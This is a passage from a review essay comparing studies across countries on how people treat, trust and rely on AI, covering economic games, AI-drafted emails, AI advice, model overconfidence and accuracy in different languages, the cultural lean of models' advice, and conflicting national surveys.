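After each game, Karpus and colleagues asked participants how they felt about the outcome, on scales from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty in both cases. Both groups were still happy with the outcome after exploiting the AI, with average ratings of 5.1 in Japan and 5.7 in the United States.

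On all six emotions, the Japanese averages were closer to the middle of the scale than the American ones, which could reflect a habit of avoiding extreme answers. Karpus and colleagues checked for this in games where both players had cooperated, and found that Japanese participants chose extreme answers as readily as Americans. There is weaker evidence that the guilt gap between the countries is wider for AI than for humans. The difference was significant at first (p = 0.031), but not after the researchers accounted for age, gender, religiosity and knowledge of game theory (p = 0.072).

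Guilt may explain why fewer Japanese responders defected on the AI, but the scores can't confirm this because they come only from people who had already defected.

A popular explanation is that Japanese religious traditions, in which objects can have souls, lead people to see machines as more humanlike. Karpus and colleagues mention this tradition and cite a study in which Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. But in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes and rated how humanlike it was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.29 for Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States combined, and 3.98 for the other six countries. If people treated machines fairly because they saw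 them as humanlike, fair treatment would be unlikely in Japan.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may have imagined a human who would benefit from the AI's winnings. The Osaka experiment tested a similar idea and found that people were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings could go to another participant, but they didn't offer it significantly more.

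### Treating a machine fairly is not obeying it

The AI in these games is an opponent whose interests partly conflict with the participant's, and a player who repays its cooperation gives up money to be fair. It does not advise participants or make decisions for them. People can treat a machine fairly even if they would never accept its judgement, and those who would cut in front of a driverless car can still follow a navigation app's directions.

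Karpus and colleagues think their result matters for traffic. A cautious driverless taxi depends on other drivers not taking advantage of its caution, so they suggest that such taxis might catch on in Tokyo sooner than in New York. They also cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers. In other research, Chinese participants reported more trust in AI than American participants did, so people who trust AI don't necessarily treat it considerately.

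The opener's role in the games resembles delegation, because an opener who cooperates gives up a sure 30 points and leaves the outcome to the other player. Japanese and American openers took this risk with an AI almost equally often (79% and 78%), and in both countries at least as often as with a human. The large difference between the countries is therefore in how people treat an AI that has already cooperated with them, rather than in whether they trust it in the first place.

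### Emails drafted by AI

An office worker who sends her boss an email drafted by AI is relying on the AI's judgement of how to address him. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied this among full-time employees in Japan and the United States. Each employee wrote three emails to an imaginary supervisor in their own language, such as a request for leave at short notice. They wrote one email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button to get an AI draft, which they could edit or ignore.

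In one draft of the request for leave, the writer bluntly tells the supervisor that missing a friend's wedding is "truly not an option for me". In the other, the writer apologizes for "this selfish request". When writing alone, Japanese participants were more apologetic and indirect than Americans, so each group had one draft in a familiar style and one in an unfamiliar style.

Sakai and colleagues measured reliance with a retention score:

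$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{words kept from the AI draft}}{\text{total words in the final email}}$$

If the final email has 150 words and 135 of them come from the draft, the score is 0.90.

| Average retention | Apologetic draft | Blunt draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese participants | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American participants | 0.937 | 0.945 |

Japanese participants kept significantly more of the draft when it was written in the familiar, apologetic style. The difference was not significant among Americans. Sakai and colleagues suggest that sending a blunt email to a superior is risky in Japan, whereas apologising too much does an American little harm.

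Some of the difference between the two groups could also come from the formula, which counts additions but not deletions. A Japanese writer who adds 20 words of apology to a blunt 130-word draft scores 130/150 = 0.87. An American who cuts 20 words of apology from a 130-word draft and changes nothing else scores 110/110 = 1. Both adapted the draft to their own style, but only the Japanese writer's score falls.

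Both groups kept most of the draft whatever its style, and style made little difference to how much they kept (three or four words in every hundred for Japanese participants). The Americans kept some of the apologies. When they started from the apologetic draft, their emails contained 4.9 more markers of politeness and indirectness per hundred words than the emails they wrote alone. Japanese emails that started from the blunt draft contained 3.7 fewer. Drafts in a familiar style changed people's emails much less (by 0.5 and 0.2 markers). Sakai and colleagues conclude that a culturally mismatched draft is more disruptive, but this is almost inevitable when people keep nine words in ten, because a mismatched draft starts further from how they write.

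The countries differed more in how many people asked for an AI draft than in how much of it they kept. Almost all Japanese participants (96.6%) asked for a draft in both tasks, compared with 64.0% of Americans. The retention scores cover only these participants, among whom Americans kept slightly more of the drafts. If emails written without a draft count as zero, average retention was at least 0.86 in Japan and no more than about 0.70 in the United States, so Japanese participants' emails contained more AI text overall.

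Americans who never requested a draft often wanted to express themselves in their own words or doubted that AI could write well. Sakai and colleagues connect the gap between the countries to a 2025 Pew survey, in which 50% of Americans but only 28% of Japanese people were more concerned than excited about AI. However, Japan scored lowest for trust in algorithms in the study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, which would suggest the opposite result. Japanese participants may also have thought that using the button was part of the task.

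None of the emails went to a real boss, so participants had nothing to gain from spending time rewriting a clumsy sentence. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of a draft people would keep at work. Keeping a draft also shows less deference than believing a diagnosis, since the writer can read every word and judge whether it is good enough.

### A trusted adviser who changed nothing

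In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

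| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

Participants rated the AI as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, but their donations did not differ significantly. The AI's advice could still have reduced donations noticeably without the experiment detecting it, because the margin of error around the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less with the AI to £1 more.

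Participants' trust in their advisers had little chance to affect what they did, so these results don't show that trust has no effect. Human and AI advisers who named an amount suggested almost the same sum, and 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 47% of the humans. A woman who plans to give £30 and hears from an adviser that £30 sounds fair will give £30 whether or not she trusts the adviser.

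When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it accommodated the participants. If it had argued for giving everything away, the experiment would have shown whether people follow an adviser they trust when its advice costs them money.

Maier and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and do not name their countries. Many were probably British, since the prize was in pounds, but the results cannot support a comparison between countries. Decisions about generosity are also unusual because they have no correct answer and most people already know roughly how generous they want to be. Trust in an adviser may matter more for a question about tax, where people have no strong view and a mistake is expensive.

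Jones and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Students followed an AI just as often when they rated it as less accurate. Neither result gives a general rule for predicting people's actions from their opinions, and any such rule might vary between countries.

Money can change how people use AI. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice substantially less often when they had money at stake. In the next experiment, the 853 participants could not choose whether they received the advice. Those with money at stake gave more correct answers because they were more likely to override the AI. Surveys and unpaid experiments may therefore overstate reliance. They may also rank countries wrongly if stakes change behaviour more in some countries than in others.

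### No paid comparison of advice-taking across countries

No published experiment appears to pay people in several countries for their decisions and measure how far they follow an AI's advice or delegate to it. The closest is the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants talked with a chatbot about everyday topics such as food, then received 100 points, convertible into money, and chose how many to send to it. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants knew that it was trying to maximise its own points.

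Making the chatbot more humanlike did not increase trust overall in the experiment. People sent almost exactly the same number of points to the most and least humanlike versions. Humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil, while in Japan a version with a name, emojis and a casual tone lowered it. These country results are tentative because only about 100 people per country used each version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not rank the countries by how much people sent. Others could do so from the public data, but the exchange rate for points varied by country, and the number of points people send depends more on how generous they expect the chatbot to be than on whether they trust its judgement.

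An older experiment, *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), did measure advice-taking, apparently without money at stake. Chinese and American participants made decisions with a robot that offered recommendations. The Chinese participants had a more negative attitude to robots and relied less on the robot's advice, the opposite of what recent polls would suggest. They changed their decisions more when the robot made its recommendations indirectly, much as Japanese participants kept more of an email draft that sounded familiar. A country's apparent willingness to follow AI may therefore depend partly on whether the AI communicates in a style familiar to people there.

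In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, of the Technical University of Berlin, paid participants for hiring and forecasting decisions and separately measured how willing each person was to delegate those decisions to an AI and to a human. Their results suggest that people are reluctant to delegate to AI less because they distrust it than because they want to make decisions themselves. Running the same experiment in Tokyo and Chicago could show whether people in Japan and the United States differ in how they see AI or in how much they like to decide things themselves.

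## How confident and directive models are in different languages

Relying on a chatbot is riskier if it is often wrong and sounds sure of itself, and both vary by language. In tests of older models, confident answers were wrong more often in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin than in English, and people were most willing to rely on them in Japanese. Newer models still tend to be less accurate in languages with little text online. The personal advice they give also changes with the language of the conversation and the country a user mentions. Even a model that makes no recommendations can briefly change what its users consider important.

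### Confidence and reliance in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each model answered the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in every language. Because models rarely express doubt unprompted, the researchers first showed them ten sample answers, half certain and half uncertain in tone. These models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

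Three proficient speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's expressions from 1 to 7 for how certain they sounded. Expressions rated 1 or 2 counted as weak ("I think"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("It is most likely") and 6 or 7 as strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). The majority decided each expression's category. Raters agreed only moderately, and least in Mandarin. Classifiers trained on these ratings sorted the Llama models' expressions.

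GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak. Linguists have found similar differences in how people speak these languages, so the model's wording seems to reflect the habits of each language's speakers.

Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o it was 11% in English and 15% to 18% in the other languages. Part of that gap exists because the model made more mistakes outside English. Its strongly worded answers were still wrong less often than its answers overall, so strong wording was some indication of accuracy. In German, strong wording from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no indication of accuracy, since about 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, about the same share as for all its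 answers.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who did the same task in that language and in English. They saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. (Mandarin was left out because the models produced too few weak expressions in it.)

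| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers in a baseline test | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| Wrong answers among strongly worded ones | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. In Japanese, for example, 14.9% of strongly worded answers were wrong and people relied on strong wording 78.9% of the time, so they would rely on a wrong answer in about 11.7% of cases, nearly 1.6 times the English figure.

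The estimate is rough because it combines errors on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions, and assumes that people follow wrong answers as readily as right ones. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which were rarer in Japanese. Participants had no money at stake and never saw the answers they were relying on. But the comparison between languages is unusually good because the same people made both sets of choices, so a general tendency among Japanese speakers to trust AI can't explain why they relied on it more in Japanese than in English.

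### The same hedge in two languages

The many weak expressions in Japanese answers protect Japanese users less than they would in English, because participants relied more on weakly and moderately worded answers in Japanese.

The same hedge could signal different levels of reliability in different languages. Suppose an assistant answering in English says "I think" in 10% of its answers, only when it is unsure, and half of those answers are right. In Japanese, it uses the equivalent phrase in 60% of its answers, mostly out of politeness, and 80% of those answers are right. A bilingual user who knows this would be sensible to check the hedged English answers and accept the hedged Japanese ones.

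When the Japanese assistant's answer really is uncertain, its hedge looks just like the polite ones, so the user accepts that answer too. A company that tested its warnings on English speakers and then translated them would overestimate how much they help in Japan.

Leaving out expressions of certainty doesn't make people rely on an AI much less. In English-language experiments, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. They looked up about 90% of the answers that expressed doubt. In another experiment, participants played 50 rounds with feedback, and an AI gave confident wrong answers in five of the first 20. Participants still scored worse in later rounds, when the AI's confidence had become a reliable guide.

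Zhou and colleagues trace some of the overconfidence to training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of pairs of answers, and in the rating data that Zhou and colleagues examined, people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. If English speakers supply most of these ratings, their bias could plausibly spread to other languages, but neither study tested this.

### How accurate newer models are in different languages

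In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as Nigeria's fertility rate, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. These are the results for five of the models on questions about Nigeria.

| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
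| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two languages can easily be due to chance, but the drops for Kimi and Mistral are too large for that. Choosing a stronger model would therefore matter more to a Yorùbá speaker than to an English speaker.

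A model can fail on such a question because it handles the language badly or because it can't supply the fact in any language. To separate these causes, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the eight models correctly answered an average of about half of the British and American questions and 20% of the Nigerian ones. In Yorùbá, those figures fell to about 27% and 11%.

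Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by more than 20 on questions about Britain and America, which the models knew more about. Even in English, accuracy was 30 points lower on the Nigerian questions than on the British and American ones. Letting the models answer Yorùbá questions in English raised accuracy by only two points, so trouble writing in Yorùbá wasn't the only problem.

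These results don't mean that models know little about Africa in general. On questions in English about all 54 African countries, the best model got 96% right on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. The Nigerian test is also narrow, because 81 of its 100 answers come from one survey report. A chatbot that looked up official figures might do much better.

Nigerian employees were among those who reported the most trust in AI at work in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, but models are poor at recalling the statistics that some of them need. Afolabi and colleagues asked models for answers without explanation, the kind of plain statement that people in the earlier experiments usually relied on.

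Other studies found smaller differences between languages. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests factual knowledge in ten languages. Gemma 4 31B scored between 57% and 67%, while Sarvam 30B, which had training specific to Indian languages, did worse in every language (33% to 49%). Models don't always do best in English. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the open model Aya-32B answered 69% of everyday-knowledge questions correctly in French, 67% in English and 61% or 62% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch.

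Some recent papers report much wider gaps but tested old models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged 80% of claims correctly in English and only 18% in Romanian. It is a small model from 2024, and because most of the claims were false, its score mainly reflects how readily it called a claim false. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that people understood text better than models in nearly every language tested, but it included older models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3.

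### An audit of advice for users from ten countries

Personal advice usually has no correct answer, so researchers look at which values the advice favours. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student hates a degree that their parents went into debt to pay for. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, a family presses for an arranged marriage, and an employee thinks their manager has made a harmful decision.

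Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored all 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. The study used four conditions to separate the effect of a user's language from the effect of naming a country.

| Language of the message | "I am from..." | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | No | 4.23 |
| The country's language | No | 3.94 |
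| The country's language | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

Jeripity Venkata tested three models and found that adding a country to an English message made the advice about half a point less individualist on average. Switching language without naming a country had a smaller effect. Once a user had named a country, the language made little further difference, and the direction of that difference depended on the model. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The Claude and Gemini results need repeating because the study covered three models and both results passed the usual significance threshold only modestly (p = 0.017 and 0.034).

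The audit's main claim is that the models' advice is, on average, more individualist than local values. Jeripity Venkata converted answers from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, to the same five-point scale as the advice and subtracted them from the advice scores. The average gap was 0.76 points (0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini). It was widest for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82). Japan was the only country where the advice appeared less individualist than the population (−0.43).

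The audit misstates the topics of four of the five survey questions behind these figures, as the World Values Survey questionnaire shows.

| Dilemmas | Topic according to the audit | What the survey question asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
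| Hated degree, wrong manager, dismissive doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion (Q6) | How important religion is in one's life |

The scores suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong questions, not just that the numbers in the paper are wrong. Germany scores as more traditional than Nigeria on "gender roles", which would be strange if the question were about women's careers but not if it were about confidence in universities. On "authority", China is at the collectivist end and Mexico at the individualist end, as expected if the question was about trusting the government.

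Jeripity Venkata writes that national scores of 1 and 5 mark the ends of the survey's answer scale, but a country could average 1 or 5 only if everyone there gave the same extreme answer. The scores more likely show where each country falls between the lowest and highest countries. If so, subtracting them from a judge's rating doesn't measure how far advice departs from what people believe.

Averaged over the three conditions, the advice for Japanese users scored 3.68, almost the same as for Mexican users (3.69) and Chinese users (3.65), so Japan stands out only because of its benchmark. This undermines Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the models reflect outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan.

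Comparisons between the three models are still valid, because the same benchmark applies to all of them and cancels out. Gemini's advice scored less individualist than that of the other two. Adding the benchmark back gives the scores for each dilemma. Advice averaged about 4.3 on the wife's career and 4.2 on the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 on contradicting a manager. The models seem to favour independence from one's family much more than from one's boss, though ten dilemmas are too few to be sure.

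These scores depend on two judge models. Their ratings were only moderately correlated (r = 0.575, or about a third of their variance shared), and no human checked them. Models from similar backgrounds may also share biases. If a judge treats individualist advice as normal, it may score that advice as balanced, and the real lean would then be stronger than the scores indicate.

The instructions told the judges which country each user came from, which could also have influenced their scores. An accidental check suggests that any such influence was small. English was the local language for Nigeria, so Nigerian users who named no country sent exactly the same messages as the American baseline. Judges scored the answers 4.17 as advice to Nigerians and 4.23 as advice to Americans.

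A high score for individualism doesn't mean that a model was directive. "Leave the degree and follow your passion" is individualist and directive, but a judge would probably also call "Only you can decide what you want from your life" individualist, even though it leaves the decision to the user. When DeepSeek-V3 separately rated how much the advice stressed personal autonomy, it gave the models about 4.6 out of 5. Some of what the audit counts as Western values may therefore be the models' habit of leaving decisions to the user.

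### A Korean persona and an answer in Korean

Researchers often study how models treat different cultures by telling a model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of another language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this produces the same advice as prompting the model in that language. They asked eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum, covering English and twelve other languages. With a persona, the model read and answered each question in English. In native-language generation, it read and answered in the other language, then translated its answer into English for comparison.

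One question was about a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback wasn't an attack and was meant to help the relationship. When it wrote in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested a much blunter reply, including "I need you to acknowledge that instead of defending yourself".

GPT-4o rated all the advice for style. Advice from personas was generally more direct, less formal and less concrete than native-language advice. It used more warm and friendly words but showed less consideration for the other person's feelings. Claude Sonnet 5 rated a sample as a second judge and found the same overall pattern. The models also chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

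| How the model received and answered the question | Confront | Less direct approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English throughout | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| English, with a native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% |
| Question in another language, answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% |
| Another language throughout | 28.8% | 57.6% |

Reading the question in another language accounted for most of the shift away from confrontation, even if the model then answered in English. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the cause. When Won and Hu translated the questions into another language and back into English, the models recommended confrontation about as often as with the original questions (35.4%). The difference between personas and native-language generation also remained when they kept only the best translations.

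Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 30.4% of cases when given a persona and 19.3% when prompted in the other languages, a gap of 11.1 points. The gap was 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 for GPT-4o, but averaged less than one point across the five open-weight models.

In Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the models recommended confrontation in 23% of cases, 11 percentage points less than in English. With personas for the same three languages, they recommended it in 28% of cases, only 6 points less than in English. A researcher who used personas to rank countries by how direct a model is with their people would therefore miss almost half of the difference. The audit avoided this mistake by having users state their own country in both English and the local language, which is closer to how people really use chatbots.

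Asking a model to answer as people from a particular culture would can make its answers less like theirs. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a standard questionnaire on cultural values. Without further instructions, five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave answers closest to those of Americans. When the researchers told the models to answer as people in France would, their answers moved further from those of real French people and closer to those of Americans. These models are no longer current, and questionnaire answers may not predict what advice a model gives.

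Neither method in Won and Hu's study has been shown to produce advice like that of Korean speakers, which is the most important test. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so even the Korean versions may describe rather American problems.

### Models that recommend nothing

A company could try to avoid these problems by making its model deferential everywhere. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested roughly this with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice to that person and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay.

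The rounds differed only in that the second involved AI. In that round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing. The models were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post.

The questionnaire describes people with various priorities, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. Rahman and colleagues grouped the ratings into openness to change (O), self-enhancement, such as achievement and power (E), conservation, such as tradition and security (C), and self-transcendence, meaning concern for others (T). They then calculated how far a participant put personal values ahead of social ones:

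$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

An invented participant with O = 4.5, E = 3.5, C = 4.0 and T = 5.0 has a personal focus of 4.07 − 4.50 = −0.43, so she leans towards social values. If her self-enhancement rating (E) rises to 4.4 and nothing else changes, her personal focus becomes −0.04, and she gives personal and social values almost equal weight.

In the experiment, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with GPT-5.4, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with participants who read the summary. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.37 to 0.51), similar in size to those in experiments designed to change people's values. Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, and participants didn't report caring much less about others.

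By the third round, which used a new dilemma, the groups that had talked to a model no longer differed significantly from the group that had read the summary. But people often consult a chatbot just before they decide something, so a short-lived shift can still influence the decision.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect it comes from the Western lean that other researchers have found in these models. Merely seeing AI-written considerations can't explain it, because the comparison group also read text written by AI. But the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and participants had to put their own thoughts into words. No group talked to a person, so any conversation about someone's career or family might have had the same effect.

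The experiment also doesn't show that anyone gave different advice as a result. Participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers didn't score whether it favoured the personal or the social option. They don't know what happens after months of daily use, when the dilemma is the user's own, or in countries where people start with different priorities.

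Users probably wouldn't notice such an influence. Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings of trust, intelligence and likeability did not significantly predict how far their values moved. A survey of trust in AI would therefore be a poor way to detect the influence.

A deferential style leaves the decision to the user, but it is not neutral. Someone who asks about a job offer far from her ageing parents may get a balanced list of considerations, but the model still has to list either the salary or her parents first and choose which to ask about next.

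## Where the studies disagree and what explains differences between countries

People in India and Saudi Arabia are among the most willing to give AI a professional role and among the most afraid of it, while people in China are willing and have little fear. Differences in the questions asked, mixed feelings and differences in how people use rating scales could all contribute to this inconsistency. Researchers have linked the differences between countries to democracy, wealth, religion, strict social norms and scarce services. Democracy has the most statistical support, but none of these explanations is well established. Nationality is also a poor guide to any one person's views. In the 35-country survey, it accounts for about 8% of the variation that remains after accounting for people's measured traits.

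### How the rankings conflict

| Country | Willingness to give AI a role (35 countries) | Fear of AI in a job (20 countries) | A third survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Near the top | Among the three highest | Few people mainly concerned about AI (Pew) |
| Saudi Arabia | Near the top | Among the three highest | High trust in AI at work (Melbourne and KPMG) |
| China | Near the top | Among the three lowest | High trust in AI at work (Melbourne and KPMG) |
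| Egypt | Near the top | Not surveyed | More negative than positive feelings (Gallup) |
| South Korea | Middle | Neither high nor low | Very comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery (International Social Survey Programme) |

The countries most willing to accept algorithmic authority aren't always the least afraid of AI. China is among both the most willing and the least afraid, but India and Saudi Arabia are only among the most willing. Japan's position also varies between studies. Its people had little fear of AI in jobs and were comfortable with robots, but they had the lowest trust in algorithms in the study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues.

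The two main surveys asked about largely different jobs. Only the job of doctor appears in both, so their conflicting results for India are mostly based on answers about different jobs. Both research teams have published their data, and comparing only the answers about doctors would be a fairer test.

The surveys also covered different kinds of acceptance. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates using AI oneself, handing decisions to it and thinking that society should adopt it. The willingness survey covered what people would let AI do for them or their children, while the fear survey covered AI working in an occupation. A man in Delhi might let an AI diagnose his cough and still be afraid of hospitals replacing their doctors with it.

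He would then be ambivalent, which is common. Flanders and Nungsari cite questionnaire research in which positive and negative attitudes to AI coexisted. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. The researchers expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military uses, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as both dangerous and necessary. Ambivalence could therefore explain why India ranks high on both lists, but not why willingness coincides with fear in India and not in China.

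### Samples, translation and timing

Both surveys were online, so online sampling can't easily explain why their results for India conflict. But they screened respondents differently. Dong and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention or comprehension check, while Yankouskaya and colleagues report excluding people who completed less than half of the survey. Careless respondents who clicked "agree" throughout could have raised measured willingness in some countries more than in others.

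Translation is harder to rule out. Both teams had their questions translated and then translated back, which catches errors of meaning but can miss differences in strength. If the word for "afraid" is closer to "uneasy" in one language and to "terrified" in another, people with the same feelings will give different ratings.

Surveys may not offer the same answers in every country. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Respondents could also say they had never heard of AI, but nobody in Morocco or Singapore was recorded as saying so, possibly because of how interviewers or translators handled the question. Elsewhere, counting "don't know" as a judgement changed the estimated share of people able to judge AI by as much as 32 percentage points.

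When the surveys were run may matter, but probably less. The willingness survey ran in mid-2023. Dong and colleagues had collected their data by March 2024, but their ethics approval number is from 2021, so some of their participants may have answered before ChatGPT appeared. In the World Values Survey data, a country's fieldwork date was almost unrelated to how favourable its people were (correlation −0.08).

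Research on political opinion suggests that the choice of survey can affect results much more than the date. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) found that different survey programmes placed the same population up to 0.7 standard deviations apart, while successive rounds of one programme differed by only 0.05 to 0.11. Opinions about AI may change faster than political attitudes, as the jump in nervousness after ChatGPT suggests. Even so, if Indians appear enthusiastic about AI in one survey and frightened of it in another, their opinions may not have changed.

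### Habits of using rating scales

People with an acquiescent response style tend to agree or choose high numbers whatever the question, and people with an extreme style tend to choose the ends of the scale. If acquiescence were common in a country, that country would rank near the top for both willingness and fear, as India and Saudi Arabia do.

Some of the results of Dong and colleagues are consistent with such a habit. When they held job requirements and matched traits constant, people who gave AI higher ratings for warmth, fairness and other traits reported slightly more fear. That would be strange if people feared AI mainly for its shortcomings, but not if some people choose high numbers for everything. (A more capable AI may also be more frightening.)

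Researchers can measure these habits if each person gives enough ratings. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), participants gave 36 ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers measured acquiescence by each person's average rating and extreme responding by the share of ones and fives. They then subtracted each person's average from every rating and divided the result by how much that person's ratings varied.

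Here is what this correction does to two invented people who rate their fear of AI in three jobs.

| | Judge | Doctor | Journalist | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Person B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 1, 0, −1 |

The correction keeps the order of the jobs but removes the 30-point difference between the two people, whether that difference came from habit or real fear. So we can't use it to determine whether Indians are more afraid than Japanese people.

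A better check would estimate the habit of giving high ratings from other questions. Participants in the fear survey each gave 48 ratings of what good doctors, judges and other workers should be like, on the same 0-to-100 scale. If India's high fear disappeared after accounting for how high Indians rated those traits, response style would be a likely explanation. The check would still be imperfect, because some people who give high ratings really do expect more from a judge.

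Respondents in China reported high willingness and low fear, so a habit of choosing high answers can't explain their results. This makes China's the better evidence of a real difference in attitudes among the conflicting results.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing national averages also assumes that a question works in the same way everywhere. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. Suppose each person has a hidden level of trust in AI from 0 to 10, and answers a question about AI doctors on a scale from 1 to 7. In country A, where doctors are plentiful, answers follow this rule:

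$$\text{answer} = 1 + 0.5 \times \text{trust}$$

In country B, a human doctor is a day's journey away, so people are more willing to accept an AI doctor at any level of trust:

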